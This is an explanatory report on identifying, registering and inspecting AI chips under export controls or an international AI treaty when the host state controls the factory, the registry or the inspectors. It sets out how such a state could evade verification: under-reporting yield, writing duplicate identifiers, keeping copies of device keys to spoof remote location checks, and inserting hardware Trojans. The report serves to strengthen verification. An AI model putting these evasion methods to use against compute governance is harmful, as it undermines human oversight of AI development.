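# Tracking AI Chips When a State Controls the Manufacturer, the Registry or the Inspectors

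## How are chips identified and tracked, and who is assumed to be cheating?

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Several groups of researchers have proposed going further, with international agreements under which states would declare what chips they have and let outsiders check. Both kinds of control require someone to identify individual chips, record who holds them and where, and inspect them from time to time.

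The tools for tracking chips are identifiers (numbers or codes that should each belong to only one chip), a registry that lists them, and inspections. These come largely from the electronics trade, where manufacturers developed them against counterfeiters. Counterfeiters are outsiders who do not control the factory whose parts they fake or the people who keep the registry. Under a treaty, the suspected cheater is a state, which may own the factory, employ the registry's staff and issue the inspectors' visas. The host state is the state whose compliance is in question and on whose territory the chips, factories or records are. The verifier is the foreign state or international body that checks the host state's compliance.

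### Why a treaty would count chips, and how far proposals have got

AI development needs people, data, algorithms and computing hardware, and a treaty could in principle control any of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds most of the alternatives to controlling hardware close to hopeless. A state can hardly prove that it has not copied a dataset, and controlling algorithms would mean controlling the people who know them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of those chips.

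Counting chips does not show what they compute, so a treaty on AI training would also need other checks. As algorithms improve, a given level of capability takes less hardware each year. Some critics think this defeats the whole approach. Its more immediate effect is that fewer hidden chips would be enough to matter, so the count has to be more accurate.

No international registry of AI chips appears to exist as of November 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, though it rates a chip registry as achievable in the near term. The most specific of these proposals is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty whose parties would accept continuous on-site verification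 of chip use at declared sites. If the treaty's technical body judged the available verification methods too weak, the owners would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved means would confirm that it stayed off.

National proposals are further along. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed that the United States require companies to register high-end chips at manufacture and report each transfer. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market. Reporting sales between two foreign companies looked much harder and would have required a drastic extension of American rules on foreign-made goods.

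The bill now closest to passing is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported on 18 November that negotiators were working it into the annual US defence bill, with a final text due in December. The act would require some way to verify where exported chips are, which could be facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called these mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's cosponsors that the company could track its chips. The bill targets smugglers and is not designed for cases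 where the manufacturer takes part in the cheating.

That makes export control a useful test bed for a treaty, but an easier case. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar (2026) writes that the same checks could later serve international AI agreements and that export enforcement is a chance to try them out.

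### One chip, from wafer test to data centre

A chip begins as a die, one of many identical rectangles that a factory (a "fab") patterns onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The fab tests each die electrically before cutting up the wafer. During this step, the test equipment gives the die an electronic chip ID (ECID) by blowing some of a row of microscopic fuses inside it, so that the pattern of blown and intact fuses encodes a number. The blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates, which together identify the die's position on a specific wafer.

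The ECID is hard to change once written, because a blown fuse stays blown. Somebody with electrical access to the finished chip could blow more fuses and spoil the number. To write a number of their own choosing, they would have to remove the package, rework the bare silicon with a focused ion beam and package the chip again, after which a laboratory could look for the damage. Writing the number the first time is easy, and the fab does it, which for Nvidia's chips is TSMC. nacicankaya infers that TSMC must keep a full archive of the identifiers it has issued, because it needs one to trace manufacturing faults. That seems likely, though the post cites no TSMC document that confirms it.

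An ECID is a number that anyone who has read it can repeat. A device key solves this problem because it is a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, with a matching public key that anyone may know. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a short file linking the public key to a genuine chip of a given model, and signs it with its own signing key. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its device key. The verifier then checks that signature against the public key in the certificate, and the certificate against the manufacturer's published key. A fake that merely repeats another chip's identifier fails because it lacks the device key needed to sign the new number. Passing the check shows that the manufacturer vouched for this key, but not how many keys it has vouched for.

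Much of this technology is already on the market. Ansari, citing a study by the RAND research institute, says that Nvidia's H100 has keys fused onto it at manufacture and accepts only signed software at start-up. Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines with strangers, and according to the RAND study they do not protect the chip from physical attack. Some researchers would prefer to derive a chip's identity from a physical unclonable function, which uses tiny accidental differences between chips so that each responds differently to the same test. Ansari says this approach still needs research on its security and feasibility.

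The next step is to enter the chip in a registry. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that a treaty might require states to tell an international organisation the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and to do the same for the machines that make them. The entry also has to track changes of ownership. In a sample record from *ICtoken* (2024), a proposal to give each chip a blockchain token, the first owner enrols the chip after fabrication and transfers it to a second owner. The second owner logs the start and end of circuit-board assembly, then adds the board's identifier to the record of each chip on it.

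An AI chip can pass through several companies before it reaches its user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller as possible stops between the designer and the data centre. At each sale, the chip can go somewhere other than the destination on its paperwork. Companies used to guard against this by having employees watch a production run at the fab, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That was expensive and open to abuse, and it does not scale to millions of chips.

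### What an inspector reads and compares

In Baker's outline, the inspector randomly picks some of the identifiers that the registry lists at a data centre, and the operator has to produce those chips. Without opening the package, the inspector reads each chip's ECID by connecting a standard adapter to the four or five metal pins of the board's test port. The inspector then compares the number in the silicon with the marking on the package, and both with the registry's entry for that location. If the chip has a device key, the inspector can also send it a challenge. In a second check, the inspector counts the chips in a server room and reads the identifiers of some of them, looking for chips that have no registry entry.

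Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If a registry lists N chips and M of them are missing or altered, the number of checks needed to find at least one bad chip with probability p is roughly log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N). For a given p, this number depends only on the share of bad chips, so a large fraud in a small population can be detected with few checks. Baker applies the formula to a deliberately extreme case, in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation involves 10,000 to 100,000 of them. A 90% chance of detection then takes between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year, which he finds comparable, relative to the size of the world economy, to what nuclear inspectors already do.

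The formula assumes that the operator cannot prepare for an inspection. Baker therefore wants inspections at short notice and at random times, with someone watching the exits so that chips cannot be moved from room to room ahead of the inspector. He also suggests a minimum holding period, to stop a facility from claiming that it has just shipped the chips in question. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits, which would give a cheating operator time to clear the site.

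Remote checks can fill in between visits. The most promising ones time a chip's reply to a signed challenge from a trusted server. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away, and a slower reply widens the area where it could be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged software for this feasible and fairly cheap, and suggested combining it with a central chip registry, so that a chip's rough measured position can be compared with its registered one. But a chip that is switched off sends no answer, and Avellar concedes that the method shows little while chips are in transit or in warehouses. Video tours are weaker still, since an operator can stage them or feed the inspector synthetic footage. Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers assessed five families of methods and found only physical inspection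 and timed signals sufficiently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

### The cheats these tools were built for

The literature on counterfeit electronics sorts fake parts by how they came about. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) lists seven categories, four of which matter for identifying and counting chips. Recycled chips are old genuine parts salvaged from discarded boards and cleaned up to look new. Remarked chips are also genuine, but carry the label of a better model. Cloned chips are made by a fab that copied the design. Overproduced chips are extras that the legitimate production line makes beyond what the design's owner ordered.

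According to *Silicon Dating* (2020), recycled parts make up 80 to 90% of counterfeit electronics. That figure is probably a poor guide to AI chips, where the known problem is the smuggling of genuine goods. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illicitly in 2024 and 2025. The margin of error is wide because researchers have to infer the total from detected schemes.

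Identifiers and registries work against recyclers, remarkers and cloners because there is something each of them cannot fake. A recycler cannot change the ECID, so a buyer who looks it up finds the true production date, provided that the manufacturer kept a database. A remarker can repaint the package, but the new marking will not match the identifier inside. A cloner can copy a circuit and even an identifier, but has no signing key to certify a device key.

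Overproducers are the closest to defeating the system because they have the real masks and machines, as well as the equipment that writes identifiers. In *ICtoken*, the design's owner never enrols the surplus chips, so they cannot be sold under the original brand. The scheme also supports active metering, a design technique that leaves a chip inoperable until the owner unlocks it. Both defences rely on an owner who is independent of the fab and wants the surplus stopped. Most existing solutions also address only one type of counterfeit, according to *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019).

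| Cheat | Writes identifiers at the fab? | Holds the manufacturer's signing keys? | Can alter the registry? | Has power over the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycler | No | No | No | No |
| Remarker | No | No | No | No |
| Smuggler | No | No | No | No, short of bribery |
| Cloner | Only in its own fab | No | No | No |
| Overproducer | Yes | Only if the designer leaves key-writing to the fab | No | No |
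| State with its own chip industry | Yes | Yes, if the keys are within its reach | Yes, if it runs the registry | Some, through access, visas and pressure on staff |

### The state as adversary

Writers on AI treaties have begun to separate these kinds of opponent. Ansari distinguishes three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, and mostly attack software by exploiting weak firmware checks or flaws in the licence validation logic. Well-resourced non-state groups can also attack the hardware of a few selected chips at a time, for instance by measuring a chip's power consumption to extract a key, or by disturbing its voltage as it checks a licence. Nation-states have semiconductor laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring, edit its circuits and reverse-engineer the whole design.

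Ansari argues that supply-chain compromise is a graver danger than laboratory attacks on single chips. Each laboratory attack takes skilled staff and scarce equipment, and repeating it thousands of times is economically implausible even for a very capable state. An attacker who inserts a backdoor at the design, packaging or foundry stage does the work once and compromises every chip in the production run.

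The same economics apply to chips without a backdoor. To disguise 10,000 finished chips by rewriting their fuses, a state would have to alter each one separately under an ion beam. If it had influence over the fab, it could have the fab write any numbers it chose during wafer test, using the ordinary equipment.

Ansari draws a practical standard from his tiers. Against companies and non-state groups, protection should make cheating more expensive than complying. Against states, it should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces someone can find later, even if nothing prevented it. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material but cannot stop a state from diverting it. Ansari says the traces might appear in inspections, in cross-sections of sample chips under a microscope, or in inconsistencies in the registry. This standard is sensible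 for altered chips but less reassuring for surplus chips that nobody has altered. A cross-section of a surplus chip would show nothing wrong, and the inspections and the registry may both depend on the suspected state.

### A host state that wants 10,000 more

A single example helps compare what such a state could do at each point in the system. The host state has fabs on its own territory that can make advanced AI chips, as few states do. It declares 100,000 chips a year to the treaty's registry, each with an ECID, a device key and an entry, and it wants another 10,000 uncounted chips.

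The numbers are illustrative, but 10,000 chips is the lower end of what Baker takes as a serious violation. For scale, he notes that Google's PaLM language model used about 6,000 chips for two months. That scale looks small by 2026. If 450,000 chips make one to two leading AI supercomputers, as Tavenner puts it, then 10,000 are about 2 to 4% of one such machine, allowing for differences between chip models. One year's surplus would not put the host state ahead of a rival who trains without limits. It would matter much more under a treaty that had throttled or switched off everyone else's large clusters, and the surplus would grow to 50,000 chips after five years.

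The extra chips could be undeclared, with no registry entry, or they could carry duplicate identifiers, meaning numbers that declared chips already bear. Both cases differ from theft of declared chips. If the host state had removed 10,000 of its 100,000 declared chips from their data centres, 22 random checks against the registry would have a 90% chance of exposing it. If each check put a hundred chips out of use for a day, as Baker assumes in his costing, the checks would use about 2,200 of the 36.5 million chip-days in a year. But no number of checks drawn from the registry would reveal 10,000 undeclared chips at an undeclared site. To detect those, an inspector has to come across the chips themselves, or find that the fab bought more wafers or used more power than 100,000 chips can explain.

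## Which anti-counterfeiting assumptions does a state break?

Checks against counterfeit chips rely on assumptions about what manufacturers, buyers and testers want. Engineers rarely state these assumptions because they nearly always hold in an ordinary market. Six of them matter for a treaty, and a host state can break all six. Its 10,000 undeclared chips come off the same production line as the 100,000 it declares, so they would pass any test built to catch fakes.

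### Identifiers and records

In an ordinary market, the company that issues chip identifiers wants each one to be unique, because duplicates would spoil the records it uses to trace faults and recall bad lots. A designer that hires an outside fab also wants unique identifiers because any surplus chips the fab sells on the side compete with the designer's own products. Designers have only weak means of preventing such sales. One is Secure Split Test, which involves the designer in testing so that the fab cannot release working chips alone. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), the industry has not fully adopted such methods because they require new industrial practices, and many design houses still "almost blindly trust the foundry".

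In the host state, the designer and the fab answer to the same government, which wants the extra chips. Whether those chips are undeclared or carry duplicate identifiers, an inspector who tests one reads a plausible electronic chip ID (ECID) and receives a valid signature. The test shows that the chip is authentic, but not whether the state declared it.

A manufacturer that keeps a product database has little to gain from false entries, because it needs the records itself and customers notice errors when they look up their parts. Under *ICtoken*, a relabelled part also fails to match its entry, which blocks the sale. But a host state that runs the registry gains from every chip it leaves out. Its extra chips cause no mismatch, because the same factory prints the package, writes the fuses and reports the identifiers. An inspector who checks every chip listed in the registry finds none missing.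 If the extra chips carry duplicate identifiers, an inspector who comes across one will find its identifier in the registry, and must notice that the entry places the chip in another building.

### Buyers and testers

Regulators learn much of what they know about counterfeits from buyers. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* explains that counterfeit chips can pass a first functional test and then fail early, which gives customers a reason to complain. A buyer who orders extra chips from the host state knows what they are and gets full performance, and so has little reason to complain. Export controls already have a version of this problem, since people who buy smuggled chips usually get what they wanted. But smuggled goods pass through resellers and customs services, some of which have a reason to report them, and a state-run surplus may involve neither.

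Testing laboratories are another defence, and in an ordinary market a customer pays them to find fakes. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the laboratory measures properties such as leakage current, timing and threshold voltage, and flags parts that fall outside the range for known genuine ones. This is difficult even with ordinary counterfeits, because genuine chips vary and age, and a representative baseline for off-the-shelf parts can be expensive to obtain.

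Extra chips from the declared line would fall inside the genuine range, so an honest laboratory would pass them. A laboratory under the host state's influence might also pass chips that the state had altered. If the host state's manufacturer supplied the baseline, even a foreign laboratory might pass altered chips, because it would be comparing them with other altered chips.

### Cheating at a loss

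Counterfeiters stop when cheating costs more than it earns, and much of hardware security works by raising the cost of cheating. A commercial overproducer also has to sell its surplus, which exposes it to customers, competitors and customs officers. Ansari mentions research that uses customs data to identify the intermediary countries through which restricted chips travel. A host state can pay for its surplus out of a defence budget and use the chips at home, so there is no customs record or suspiciously low price to detect.

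In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume an opponent that spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating verification. They caution against inferring what a state could do from what companies now do to save money. A security measure that added $5,000 to the cost of cheating on each chip would put most counterfeiters out of business. A state cheating on 10,000 chips would spend an extra $50 million, about 1% of a $5 billion programme. Scher and Thiergart therefore want verification to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. They add that weaker measures could still be useful in combination.

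### Independence and collusion

These failures would matter less if the factory, the registry and the laboratory were independent of one another, because a false declaration by the factory would conflict with the registry's records or the laboratory's findings. In an ordinary market they are usually separate companies, and each would risk its business and possibly prosecution by covering for another, but in the host state one government can instruct all three.

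| Assumption | Why it fails for a host state | What it was protecting |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer wants identifiers to be unique | The government wants surplus chips and can have the fab repeat or withhold numbers | The link between one number and one chip |
| The database owner has no reason to lie | The state gains from every chip missing from the registry | The completeness of the list from which inspectors draw their sample |
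| Buyers are victims and will complain | The buyer is a state project that ordered the chips | Free detection by thousands of users |
| Checkers want to find fakes | The state can influence its own laboratories, and the extra chips are genuine anyway | The value of a test result |
| Maker, record keeper and checker are independent | All three answer to one government | Cross-checks, in which one party's records expose another's lie |
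| Cheating must pay commercially | The state pays for a strategic advantage and has nothing to sell | Security that works by making an attack too expensive |

Collusion is secret cooperation between parties whose independence a system relies on. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes a method for comparing groups of colluders. The analyst decides what the adversary wants and which attack would achieve it, then works out at which of eight stages in a chip's life the attack is possible. The stages run from concept and design through manufacturing, testing and provisioning (loading keys and other data) to use and disposal. The analyst then ranks combinations of colluders on a scale from 0 to 10 and weighs the cost of securing each stage against the benefit.

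In one of the two examples, the adversary wants to insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuit. Only designers, manufacturers, and integrators, who combine circuit blocks from different sources, can do this. If all three collude, the severity is 10. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters more because someone who knows the circuit can choose a trigger so rare that testing is unlikely to set it off. A manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which is easier to detect.

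Rekhi and colleagues intend these numbers only to rank the combinations, not to measure how much worse one is than another, because one analyst may care about how fast an attack is and another about its chance of success. The scores also leave out how likely any group is to collude. The ranking changes with the attack. Ordinary users become dangerous if the adversary wants to steal a chip's design, because they have a working chip to study, but they have no way to insert a Trojan.

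The ranking would have to change again for extra chips. Provisioning is excluded from the Trojan example because nobody can add a circuit at that stage, but a surplus chip needs a valid device key, so the state would need the help of whoever loads the keys. The eight stages do not include the registry keeper. The state would not need that person's help if the fab failed to report the chips, but would need it to change an existing entry.

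A more basic difficulty is that the framework treats colluders as members of separate organisations, so that securing one stage removes one adversary. When the whole supply chain lies within one state, the same government controls every stage. To secure the design stage against that government, a verifier would have to move it abroad or have foreigners present during the design work. If the government decided to cheat, the severity would normally be 10.

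### What the law lets a government order

A government does not have to recruit colluders one by one if the law already obliges them to help. Statutes set out which orders a firm would find hard to refuse, but they are a poor guide to what a state will actually do, since it can also use ownership, promotions or threats.

China imposes the broadest duty to help. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know of it. Other articles allow intelligence staff to enter restricted premises, question people, inspect files and requisition buildings. Staff may also ask customs and border officials to exempt them from inspection. Obstruction and leaks can both lead to detention for up to fifteen days,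 or prosecution if the act is a crime.

English translations of Article 14 of China's intelligence law differ on whether agencies may "request" or "require" help. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Government of Canada, uses "request". The legal portal China Justice Observer, which also records a 2018 amendment to the law, uses "require". The difference may be small in practice, given the penalties for obstruction, though the law does not make clear whether a polite refusal counts as obstruction. The law also obliges agencies to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organisations, and lets anyone report abuses, but a factory manager would have to report them to the state.

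The intelligence law covers information and assistance, but a government that wants more chips needs production, and for that China has its defence legislation. Article 11 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), in China Daily's English text, makes organisations and individuals legally responsible if they refuse their national defence obligations. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that a revision of the mobilisation law, in force from 1 October 2026, covers military research and the requisition and expropriation of civilian resources, with compensation. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* describes the revision as likely to improve China's ability to mobilise civilian resources, possibly including its AI sector, in a conflict or in a confrontation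 short of war. The institute is an American think tank, and its assessment mainly concerns an invasion of Taiwan.

The United States can also direct production. The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorises the president to make any firm capable of the work accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and perform them ahead of its other orders, according to govinfo's *Priority in contracts and orders*. The same section lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, according to Justia's *Priority in contracts and orders* (2018). A president could use this power to put 10,000 extra AI chips at the head of a fab's queue. Hiding them from a treaty registry would need some other legal basis, because the power concerns what a factory makes and for whom. Presidents also use the act in milder ways. In 2026, Donald Trump invoked its section on voluntary agreements with industry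 over munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* is a useful example of compulsion combined with secrecy, although it covers telecommunications and postal operators and so would not apply to a chip maker. A minister can give an operator, including one outside the United Kingdom, a technical capability notice requiring it to take specified steps so that it can help with surveillance. Those steps can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. Under section 255, the recipient must comply, and neither it nor its employees may disclose the notice's existence without permission. The act also provides for national security notices, and Part 9 treats any conduct they require as lawful for all purposes.

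The minister must consult the recipient before issuing a technical capability notice, a Judicial Commissioner must approve it, and it lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements. These safeguards protect the recipient and the British public, but none of them would warn a foreign verifier. A similar law for chip makers would let a democracy order a fab to repeat identifiers and forbid anyone there to mention it.

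Foreign ownership of a factory gives only partial protection. ODNI, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, believes Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence work. This is one government's reading of a rival's laws, but a verifier that relied on a foreign-owned fab would have to allow for the possibility.

### What a government cannot easily control

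A government can order people to keep a secret but cannot be sure they will. Rekhi and colleagues reason that more colluders insert more Trojans, which improves the odds that at least one goes undetected. A state hiding surplus chips has less reason to add people, because each one might reveal the secret.

Suppose that each person who knows about the extra chips has a 0.5% chance per year of telling someone abroad, independently of the others. This figure is an illustrative guess. If 200 people know, the secret has a 37% chance of lasting one year and less than a 1% chance of lasting five. If 30 people know, the chances are 86% and 47%. The host state would therefore limit how many people know, and it probably could, because a technician who processes wafers does not need to know which ones the state has declared. The calculation is crude because the risks are not independent. Punishing one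 leaker frightens the others, while a political crisis could lead many people to talk at once.

Scher and Thiergart judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, and say these could verify claims about chip production, among other things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes both, but concedes that sting operations, which work against smugglers, are probably no use against a state. It expects whistleblowers because states would sign such a treaty only amid widespread concern about AI, which some insiders would share. This is plausible when the treaty is signed, but seems weaker ten years later, or in a country where people rarely hear that concern in public. An engineer who believed the other side was also cheating might even consider it a patriotic duty to help produce surplus chips.

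Foreign suppliers also limit what the state can hide. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and they think tracking critical equipment such as lithography machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years. That makes it hard to hide an entire fab, but it does much less to stop a declared fab from making 10% more than it reports, because a supplier knows which machines it delivered and not how many wafers they processed. This leverage may not last. Ansari estimates that the most important hardware safeguards need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread, which is about as long as he expects chip manufacturing to remain so concentrated.

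The extra chips also have to run somewhere, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification could rely mainly on searching for secret data centres, because AI chips are easy to hide among other computers. They think a search might work if the sites that mattered held more than 50,000 chips. The host state's annual surplus is well below that, and even five years' surplus would only just reach it if the state put all the chips in one place.

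Whether these limits deter a government depends on what it would lose. Let d be the chance of discovery, G the gain if the surplus stays secret and L the loss if it is discovered. Cheating is worthwhile on average if (1 − d)G is greater than dL. A loss as large as the gain is enough to deter if the chance of discovery is 50%, but at 10% the loss has to be nine times the gain.

A counterfeiter risks losing its stock and perhaps going to prison, while the host state risks losing the treaty that makes its surplus valuable. If exposure led rivals to resume training, the state would lose its advantage and face the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. A government that thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated would not worry much about that. Scher and Thiergart point out that the benefits of more capable AI go to whoever develops it, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone, so a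 state that considers the risk fairly low may still decide to race ahead.

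## What can a state do through a chip factory it controls?

Everything an inspector reads about a chip, from its ECID to the certificate for its device key, originates at or near the factory. A government that controls a chip factory can misuse it in four main ways. It can report fewer chips than the factory makes, write the same identifier into two chips, keep copies of the device keys, or alter the circuit. Only an altered circuit leaves evidence in the finished chip that a laboratory could detect.

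### Under-reported output

A fab's output is the number of wafers it processes, times the number of dies on each wafer, times the yield, which is the share of dies that work. The host state could lie about any of these, but the yield is probably the easiest to lie about. Outsiders can trace wafer purchases and machine hours, but fabs treat their yields as trade secrets, and yields change as engineers fix faults.

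Suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI dies and the fab reports a yield of 60%. At that yield, the fab needs about 2,800 wafers to make the host state's 100,000 declared chips. If the real yield is 66%, the same wafers produce 110,000. The wafer purchases and electricity bills would still match the declaration, because the 10,000 extra chips are dies that the fab reported as scrap. A verifier could ask to see the scrap, which would be 10,000 dies short. The fab could make up the shortfall with deliberately spoiled dies, but it would have to buy about 170 more wafers to make them.

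Testing a surplus chip cannot show that the fab left it out of a report. The ECID might give an indirect clue if it records the die's wafer and its position on that wafer. If the fab had reported the die at that position as scrap, the chip would disprove the report. An inspector could also read the ECIDs of all the declared chips from one wafer and map the gaps. Real defects tend to cluster, for instance near the edge, so evenly scattered gaps would look odd. But a careful fab could take its surplus from areas where failures are common, or write false positions, so this evidence is weak at best.

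### One identifier in two chips

A fab can use its ordinary test equipment to give two chips the same identifier, and each chip looks normal when examined alone. How easily an inspector finds the duplicate depends on where the state puts it.

Suppose that the host state mixes its 10,000 duplicates into its declared data centres, so that 110,000 chips share 100,000 identifiers. An inspector who reads chips at random and looks only for repeated numbers needs about 1,700 readings for a 90% chance of finding a pair. An inspector who also compares each chip's location with the registry needs about 25 for the same chance of finding a duplicate, because one chip in eleven is in the wrong place. The host state would therefore keep the duplicates in buildings that inspectors do not visit. There they are as hard to find as undeclared chips, and they are easier to get through customs, because an officer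 who looks up the number finds a valid entry and the declared chip's paperwork can also be used for the duplicate.

Device keys make it harder to give two chips the same identifier. If the chips have different keys, the manufacturer has to certify both, and anyone with a full list of certificates can see two for the same identifier. A state that wanted to avoid this would copy the key as well.

### Copied device keys

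Keys enter a chip at the provisioning stage, which Rekhi and colleagues place after manufacturing and testing. If a key is loaded from outside the chip, whoever runs the loading equipment can save a copy. Any computer with that copy can sign challenges as if it were the chip. The host state could then move the chip out of its declared data centre and leave a cheap server there to answer the verifier's location checks.

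Examining the chip cannot reveal that the fab kept a copy of its key, because the copy is elsewhere and the chip is unchanged. Protection against tampering does not help either. Ansari describes FlexHEG, a proposed security system for AI chips that would wipe its secrets, and possibly blow fuses, if it detected an intrusion. That defends against somebody who opens the chip later, but a fab that already has the key does not need to open it. A foreign signature on the certificate would not show whether anyone had kept the secret half of the key.

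In a better design, the chip generates its own key and never releases it. The verifier then has to know that no hidden path leads the key out of the chip and that the key generator is truly random, because a maker that can predict the generator's output does not need a copy of the key. Cheating would then require altering the circuit, rather than committing an undetectable fraud in the factory's files.

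People who handled the keys might report a violation, but Harack and colleagues see severe limits to interviews and whistleblowing when the stakes are high. The inspected state can keep interviewers away from anyone who saw a violation, or give the work only to people it trusts. Both are easier with key loading because it needs few people.

### Altered circuits

A state that only wants uncounted chips doesn't need a hardware Trojan, because ordinary surplus chips are enough. Trojans matter if the treaty relies on the chip's own functions, such as a usage log, a location check or a key generator, because the state could build a chip that only appears to perform them correctly. Harack and colleagues therefore say that reliable hardware governance often requires checking that the hardware contains no means of circumventing that governance.

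| What the factory does | Mark in the finished chip | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reports its output | None | Finding a surplus chip, or counting all the dies including scrap |
| Writes one identifier into two chips | None in either chip alone | Reading both chips, or reading one in the wrong place |
| Keeps copies of device keys | None | A leak, or one key in use in two places |
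| Alters the circuit | Yes, though it may be only a few cells | Imaging a sample of chips and comparing them with a trustworthy design |

### Why finished chips are hard to check

An inspector would ideally image every chip and leave it working. X-ray tomography can in theory do this, but so far it has needed X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is simpler but cannot show enough detail. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, consider it more realistic to grind or etch the chip down and photograph it with a scanning electron microscope, which usually destroys it.

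Testers can also look for an added circuit by measuring an intact chip's power consumption or emissions. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), this typically works only if the Trojan is no smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the whole design. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so by that rule a Trojan of fewer than 8 million transistors would usually go unnoticed. Designers can add a circuit that checks the chip for changes, but according to the same paper, a dishonest fab can alter that circuit too.

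A fab can even alter a chip without changing its layout, by changing the transistors' doping (the traces of impurities that determine how silicon conducts). Special microscopy can make doping visible, but the 2015 paper calls this extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. It cites an estimate that good images of a chip's contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

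Since detailed imaging destroys the chip, an inspector can examine only a sample. One chip is enough if the state has altered the whole production run and the images are good enough to show the change. If the state has altered one chip in a hundred, the inspector has to destroy about 230 randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of including an altered one. Even then, examining one chip does not prove that the intact chips from the same wafer are identical to it.

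### How well imaging works on older chips

The best-known public test of destructive imaging is "Red Team vs. Blue Team", a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, team member Thorben Moos had designed several chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the design files. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, and all four are much older than those used for leading AI chips.

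The team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files to create small mismatches. His colleagues then searched for them without knowing what or where they were. They prepared the chips, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used an algorithm to compare the images with the files one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a ready-made block that performs a simple logical operation. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

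The 2023 method found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were at 28 nanometres, so the overall rate overstates how well the method works on newer chips. Dorschel and colleagues report separate results for the changes that replaced one cell with another, six in each generation. The method caught all 18 in the three older generations but only three of the six at 28 nanometres. About 70% of its false alarms on these cells were also at 28 nanometres.

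False alarms become a serious burden on larger chips. At the 2023 rate of about one for every 3,000 cells, analysts would have more than 300,000 places to check on a chip with a billion cells. At a minute each, that would take one person working full time about three years.

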